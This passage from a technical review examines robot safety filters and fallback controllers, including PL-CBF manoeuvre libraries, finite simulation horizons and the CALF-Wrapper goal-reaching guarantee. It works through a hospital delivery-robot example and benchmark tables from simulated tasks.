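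| MB-CBF | Library, smallest correction | 0% | 85% | 84% |
| PL-CBF-MI | Library, smallest correction | 34% | 82% | 16% |
| PL-CBF | Library, largest volume | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the warehouse, a library of 66 manoeuvres with the smallest-correction rule failed more often than a single fallback that flew back towards the previous waypoint. A library therefore needs a good rule for choosing from it. PL-CBF-MI is the fairest test of the smallest-correction rule because it differs from PL-CBF mainly in how it chooses, and it failed in all three simulations. However, MB-CBF's result on the highway shows that choosing the smallest correction does not always fail.

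The last column is a reason not to expect too much from a library. With a single fallback, policy CBF failed once in 100 runs, which is statistically indistinguishable from PL-CBF's zero failures, and it took a quarter of PL-CBF's computing time. PL-CBF's developers also chose the fallbacks for its competitors. For example, the drone's only fallback in the warehouse was to turn back, and a different one might have done better.

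Having only one fallback also limits speed. In a separate highway test, Kim and colleagues looked for the highest speed at which each method passed all six fixed obstacle layouts. With stopping as the only fallback, no method passed at more than 2.75 m/s. With a lane change instead, the best method reached 5 m/s. PL-CBF passed at 10 m/s, the highest speed tested.

### What a 7.2-second simulation can guarantee

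The filter's simulation ends after 7.2 seconds. If the robot is retreating at 2.85 m/s with a lead of more than 1.08 metres, the stretchers do not catch it within that time, so the filter classifies the retreat as safe. But the retreat is unsafe unless the robot passes a door on the way.

Knoedler and colleagues proved that a finite horizon is sufficient if the most dangerous moment of the manoeuvre always falls within it. When a robot brakes for a door from 1.5 m/s, that moment comes when it stops, 1.5 seconds later. When it retreats from faster stretchers, the danger grows until they reach it, which may be long after the simulation has ended. In the team's simulations of a Segway, a filter with a 5-second horizon certified unsafe states as safe, while a 10-second horizon gave much the same result as a 30-second one.

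Kim and colleagues show that PL-CBF can guarantee safety for an unlimited time if the library contains a manoeuvre that ends in a state where the robot can remain safely. They describe this argument as conceptual because it assumes an unlimited horizon. The robot can remain safely in a side room that no stretcher will enter, but not in the open corridor. The selection rule does not distinguish between the two, so it could select a retreat that permits many commands over a room entry that permits few. A designer could accept only manoeuvres that end in a refuge, but this would exclude any room more than 20.5 metres away, the furthest the robot can travel in 7.2 seconds at 2.85 m/s.

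The paper also gives a condition for when a library is good enough. Suppose an escape route stays at least 30 centimetres from every obstacle. A manoeuvre in the library that always stays within 20 centimetres of that route has at least 10 centimetres of clearance, so it is safe too. This is why adding headings helps. After one metre of travel, the nearest of four evenly spaced headings can be 77 centimetres from the ideal straight path, compared with 5 centimetres for 64 headings. In the warehouse, PL-CBF's failure rate fell from 8% with four headings to 0% with 64. But the robot can't check the condition while driving, because nobody knows the ideal route in advance.

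Every simulated manoeuvre also depends on a prediction of where the stretchers will be. At 3 m/s they cover 21.6 metres in 7.2 seconds, so if the robot underestimates their speed by 10%, its prediction is off by more than two metres at the end. Staff may also turn into the room the robot has chosen. The prediction of the robot's own motion can be wrong as well. Knoedler and colleagues flew a small drone past an obstacle along six paths, and the drone collided every time when its safety filter assumed a perfect model. A version of the filter that simulated the fallback under 64 random disturbances kept the drone safe. Doing the same for a library of 50 manoeuvres would take 3,200 simulations per cycle.

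The simulation also checks for collisions only at discrete time steps. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that a set of states certified this way is looser than the true safe set. At corridor speeds, a robot and a stretcher moving towards each other get 29 centimetres closer in a 0.05-second time step, so the filter needs at least that much extra margin, or a way to estimate their distance between steps.

Computing time is moderate because the simulations are independent. In the warehouse, increasing the library from 6 to 66 manoeuvres raised the average time per cycle from 13.5 to 23.4 milliseconds on a laptop. PL-CBF-MI needed 833 milliseconds because it set up a separate optimisation problem for each manoeuvre. On a real drone's onboard computer, PL-CBF took about 32 milliseconds with 20 manoeuvres, and the drone needed a new command every 50 milliseconds. These times are averages, but a safety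 filter has to meet its deadline even in the slowest cycle.

Tests on real hardware were much easier than the corridor. A small rover with 50 manoeuvres drove among three pedestrians for three minutes at up to 0.8 m/s, and a motion-capture system supplied everyone's position. The drone avoided virtual spheres whose positions and velocities the software knew exactly. Neither robot had to escape something faster than itself that blocked the whole passage.

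### The same corridor with one fallback planner

If the delivery robot's only fallback is to stop, no state in which the stretchers are approaching is recoverable, however far away they are. The robot will still be standing in the way no matter how early the monitor hands over control. Braking is still a common fallback. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses full braking to a standstill as the only backup for learned driving policies. It assumes in its predictions that every vehicle brakes in the same way and comes to rest, which the stretchers do not do.

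The planners described earlier would not find the side room by themselves. A velocity-obstacle planner would find no permitted velocity once the stretchers were close, because the robot would have to back away faster than it can drive. A* would mark the stretchers as blocked cells and correctly report that no route to the goal exists, but it would not send the robot to the side room, because that room is not on any route to the goal.

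An engineer could fix this without replacing the planner. While the robot is driving, A* can also plan a route to each nearby room, and the monitor can simulate which of these routes the robot could complete before the stretchers arrive. The monitor also has to hand over control while at least one route still works. That may be before the robot passes the last open door, when the corridor ahead still looks clear.

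When the robot's ordinary controller is a learned policy, including it in PL-CBF's library is difficult because the filter has to simulate what the policy would do over the next few seconds. If the network uses three laser distances, a program can calculate them from a map, but if it uses camera images, the program has to generate the images the robot will see. An engineer can leave the network out of the library, but the filter then checks only the fallbacks for safety and will sometimes interrupt the network when it is already steering the robot out of the corridor.

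## A wrapper that guarantees the goal is reached

A robot that escapes into a side room and stays there is safe from the stretchers but never delivers its parcel, and collision checks cannot detect this failure. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) addresses this problem with CALF-Wrapper, a program that decides at every step whether to carry out the command of a trained policy or that of the fallback. It grew out of work such as *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024), whose method preserved a simple controller's ability to reach the goal while a network was still learning.

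### What the theorem states

The designer first specifies a goal set, which contains all the states that count as arrival. For the delivery robot, these might be all positions within 20 centimetres of the door. Let d(S_t) be the distance between the system's state at step t and the goal set. A controller has the goal-reaching property if, from every possible starting state,

$$P\big[\,d(S_t) \to 0\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

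where ε is the accepted probability of failure.

The theorem mainly assumes that the fallback has the goal-reaching property and that the critic's output has a finite upper limit. The critic is a second network, trained alongside the learned policy, that estimates the total future reward from a given state. If both assumptions hold, the combined system has the goal-reaching property with the same ε as the fallback.

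The critic's limit is easy to enforce. If every reward in a task is zero or negative, the true total reward can't be above zero, so the program replaces any higher estimate with zero. The assumption about the fallback is much harder to meet, because the designer has to show that it holds for every state the learned policy might leave the robot in.

### The switching rule

The wrapper stores the critic's estimate for the starting state as a record to beat. At every later step, it works as follows:

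1. If the system is in the goal set, use the fallback.
2. Otherwise, compute the critic's estimate for the present state. If it beats the record by at least a threshold ν, use the learned policy for this step and store the estimate as the new record.
3. If it does not, use the learned policy anyway with probability ρ_t, and leave the record unchanged.
4. In all other cases, use the fallback.

Suppose the record is −300 and ν is 0.04. An estimate of −299.90 beats the record by 0.10, so the learned policy acts and the record becomes −299.90. If the next estimate is −299.88, the improvement of 0.02 is less than ν, so the fallback acts unless the random draw selects the learned policy.

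The random draw keeps the wrapper from rejecting a good policy because of small fluctuations in the critic. Its probability has to shrink over time, so that the sum of all the ρ_t is finite. Malaniya and colleagues use

$$\rho_t = p\,\lambda^t,$$

where p is the initial probability and λ is a number below 1.

The rule checks whether the situation has improved, but not whether the learned policy's command is dangerous. Malaniya and colleagues state that the rule does not prevent collisions.

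### Why a poor learned policy cannot break the guarantee

The proof counts how often the learned policy can act. Each time it acts because of the critic, the record rises by at least ν, and the record can't pass the critic's upper limit. If the first estimate is −200, the limit is 0 and ν is 0.04, this can happen at most 5,000 times. Random draws can add only finitely many more, because their probabilities have a finite sum. (This holds with probability 1.)

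The fallback therefore steers alone after some step. The learned policy may have left the system in a bad position, but the fallback works from every starting state, so it still reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε.

This argument does not assume that the learned policy is competent or that the critic is accurate. Malaniya and colleagues tested whether the critic's accuracy matters by adding random errors to it, with a typical size of up to 200 times ν. In four simulated tasks, the system still reached the goal in all 100 runs at every noise level. A likely reason is that, under the rule, a large upward error sets a record that later estimates rarely beat, so the fallback has control for most of the remaining time.

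However, the argument fails if the learned policy can do something irreversible. No fallback can get a robot to the goal once the robot has fallen down a staircase or drained its battery, so the assumption about the fallback is false.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long the robot takes to arrive. A second theorem gives probability bounds on the arrival time, under stronger assumptions, but these bounds can be very loose. Suppose the fallback always needs 300 uninterrupted steps to arrive, and the learned policy can interrupt it 5,000 times. If every interruption comes just before arrival, the journey takes about 1.5 million steps, or more than eight hours at 50 steps per second. The theorem alone therefore can't explain why a system arrives within a 30-second test, because that depends on how its controllers behave.

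### An underwater vehicle and a contaminated zone

The clearest example is a simulated underwater vehicle that starts in deep water and has to reach an opening at the surface. A contaminated zone lies across the direct route. The vehicle loses 5 points for every step it spends in the zone. It also loses smaller amounts for being far from the opening and for moving fast.

The fallback is a simple feedback controller that pushes the vehicle towards the opening and damps its speed. It has no information about the zone and drives the vehicle straight through it. The zone is 1.2 units high on the centre line, so crossing it at one unit per second, with 50 steps per second, takes 60 steps and incurs a 300-point penalty.

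A learned policy can do better by taking a detour. The paper's drawing of this detour shows the desired behaviour, not a recorded run, so the evidence that the policy helps comes from the scores.

The team saved copies of the learned policy and its critic during training, then picked a weak, a medium and a strong copy based on the policy's average return (total reward per run). The table shows the share of 100 runs that reached the goal, the average return, and the share of actions that came from the fallback. The Conservative, Guarded, Balanced and Almost Open wrapper settings make increasing use, in that order, of random draws in favour of the learned policy.

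| Controller | Weak policy | Medium policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 100%, −660, 100% | 100%, −660, 100% | 100%, −660, 100% |
| Conservative | 100%, −1,148, 89% | 100%, −825, 88% | 100%, −560, 88% |
| Guarded | 100%, −1,889, 83% | 100%, −1,293, 82% | 100%, −498, 83% |
| Balanced | 45%, −4,042, 51% | 97%, −1,644, 55% | 100%, −521, 80% |
| Almost Open | 10%, −5,647, 9% | 2%, −2,933, 6% | 100%, −537, 79% |
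| Learned policy alone | 5%, −5,824, 0% | 1%, −2,983, 0% | 100%, −539, 0% |

With the weak policy, the Conservative setting raised arrivals from 5% to 100%. But its return was much worse than the fallback's alone, and with the Guarded setting the loss was almost three times as large as the fallback's. The wrapper guarantees only arrival. If contamination damaged a real vehicle, the operator would have done better to use the fallback alone than to combine it with either the weak or the medium policy.

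The strong policy reached the goal in every run by itself, so the wrapper did not increase the number of arrivals. The Guarded setting still scored significantly better than either controller alone. It uses the learned policy mostly at the beginning, when a detour is most useful, and the fallback mainly for the last stretch, which probably explains the gain.

The same pattern appears across all four tasks. Wrapping a strong policy gave a significantly higher return than the fallback in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and setting. Wrapping a weak policy gave a significantly higher return in only one combination and a significantly lower return in 15. An engineer therefore has to measure a policy's quality before wrapping it, even though the guarantee holds regardless of quality.

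### What the guarantee costs

In the second task, a standard control problem, a motor has to swing a pendulum up and hold it within about three degrees of upright. Each run lasts ten seconds. The table gives the strong policy's results under all six settings. The target is the minimum average share of steps that the learned policy would get from the random draws if the wrapper did not reserve the goal set for the fallback.

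| Controller | Target | Reached goal | Return | Fallback actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | – | 100% | −373 | 100% |
| Conservative | 0% | 100% | −215 | 88.3% |
| Guarded | 10% | 100% | −203 | 84.7% |
| Moderate | 35% | 100% | −215 | 76.8% |
| Balanced | 50% | 100% | −220 | 73.5% |
| High | 70% | 92% | −274 | 66.7% |
| Almost Open | 95% | 84% | −306 | 59.6% |
| Learned policy alone | – | 77% | −341 | 0% |

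The Conservative setting raised the success rate from 77% to 100%, but the fallback supplied 88.3% of the actions. The wrapper may therefore achieve its guarantee by rarely using the learned policy.

That share is misleading, because the wrapper always uses the fallback once the pendulum is upright. Even in the Almost Open setting, where the fallback should get only about one step in twenty outside the goal set, it supplied 59.6% of the actions, so the pendulum must have been in the goal set for about 58% of the time. If the same was true in the Conservative setting, the swing-up took about 84 of the 200 steps, and the learned policy supplied 23 of them. A similar estimate for the underwater vehicle gives the learned policy more than half of the steps before arrival. Reporting the fallback's share separately for the journey and for the time in the goal set would make these estimates unnecessary.

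On the pendulum, the guarantee did not reduce the return. The Conservative setting scored significantly better than the fallback. It also scored higher than the learned policy, but that difference could be due to chance.

The settings with less than 100% success don't contradict the theorem. In the Almost Open setting, the chance that a random draw favours the learned policy is still about 90% at the end of the run, so the run ends long before the fallback gets lasting control. In the Guarded setting, that chance falls to about 60% after ten steps and below 1% after a hundred. Malaniya and colleagues recommend Guarded as the default. Guarded and Conservative both reached the goal in every run of all four tasks, at all three levels of policy quality. For a single table entry, 100 successes in 100 runs support a true success rate above about 97%. Each task had only one training run, so the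 results don't show how much success rates would vary between training runs.

In the third task, a robot crosses a one-metre square at constant speed and can earn 50 points by catching a moving treasure on the way. The fallback ignores the treasure and scores −30. With the strong policy, the Conservative setting scored 23 points with the fallback supplying 70% of the actions, and the Guarded setting scored 33 with the fallback supplying 56%. These runs end when the robot reaches the goal, so time spent in the goal set does not inflate the percentages.

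Here the guarantee did come with lower returns. The medium policy reached the goal in only 3% of runs by itself, yet it earned a significantly higher return alone than with either wrapper setting. The conservative setting also earned significantly less than the strong policy alone. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, claimed to have proved that the wrapper preserves or improves the learned policy's performance. The 2026 abstract drops this claim, and these results contradict it.

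The improvement was smaller on the fourth task, swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The strong policy alone succeeded in 92% of runs, and with either cautious setting every run succeeded.

Engineers can also train the network itself to reach the goal. The team did this by raising the penalty for failure during training until the expected success rate was at least 95%. Late in training, these networks reached the goal in 99% to 100% of runs without any fallback. Early in training, their success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the task. The wrapper is therefore most useful for raising the arrival rate of a partly trained policy, but that is also when it is most likely to score worse than the fallback alone.

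### Could A* with a local planner be the fallback?

Malaniya and colleagues tested simple feedback controllers as fallbacks, and only in simulation. The following analysis applies the assumptions of their theorem to A* with a local planner and is not based on experiments.

On a complete, correct and unchanging map, A* comes close to meeting the assumption. Each move along a shortest route reduces the remaining distance, so a delivery robot at one end of the 20-metre corridor is at most about 400 five-centimetre moves from the other end. It arrives if the local planner always completes the next move within a fixed time.

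The dynamic window approach does not ensure this, because it can stop in front of an obstacle and stay there. A simpler local planner would be easier to prove correct. It could turn the robot on the spot towards the next point on the route, drive straight there and stop. With points one metre apart and a limit of 1 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, each metre takes two seconds and the corridor takes 40 seconds. That is about twice as long as driving at a steady 1 m/s, but the theorem allows a slow fallback.

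The requirement that the fallback work from every state is harder to meet, because the learned policy may drive towards a wall too fast for any planner to stop in time. The engineer would have to restrict the theorem to recoverable states and add a stopping test beneath both controllers to keep the robot in those states. The fallback must then reach the goal with the test switched on. If the test stops the robot 30 centimetres from any wall, but the robot has to come within 20 centimetres of one to reach the parcel shelf, it will avoid the wall but never reach the shelf. There must also be a route to the goal from every place the learned policy can reach, which rules out one-way doors with no way back.

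Localisation errors count towards ε. If the fallback permanently loses track of the robot's position in one delivery out of a hundred, the wrapper can guarantee at most a 99% chance of reaching the goal.

Policies trained by imitation usually have no critic, but the first theorem's proof uses only the critic's upper limit. An engineer could therefore replace the critic with the negative of the remaining A* distance. With ν set to five centimetres, the learned policy could beat the record at most 400 times on a 20-metre route, each time by bringing the robot closer to the goal than before. This bound would be much tighter than the one in the underwater example, but the fallback would also take control during any useful detour unless the route costs already reflected the reason for the detour.

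A* with a local planner does not meet the assumption in general when obstacles move, because a deadlock, an outdated obstacle on the map, or a door that keeps opening and closing can stop the robot from ever reaching the goal.

The property can still hold if the traffic also meets a condition. Suppose that from every state, whatever has happened before, the fallback has at least a 10% chance of reaching the goal within the next five minutes. After 50 of these periods, a little over four hours, the chance that the robot has not reached the goal is at most 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, and it keeps falling towards zero. To justify the 10%, the engineer would need evidence about the people and vehicles in the building as well as the planner. The condition also rules out deadlocks, damaging collisions and permanently closed corridors.

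The wrapper would still need a separate collision filter. In the hospital corridor, that filter would have to override the A* fallback and send the robot into a side room. The robot would then reach its goal only if the filter eventually let it back into the corridor long enough to finish the journey. Malaniya and colleagues leave guaranteeing both arrival and safety to future work.
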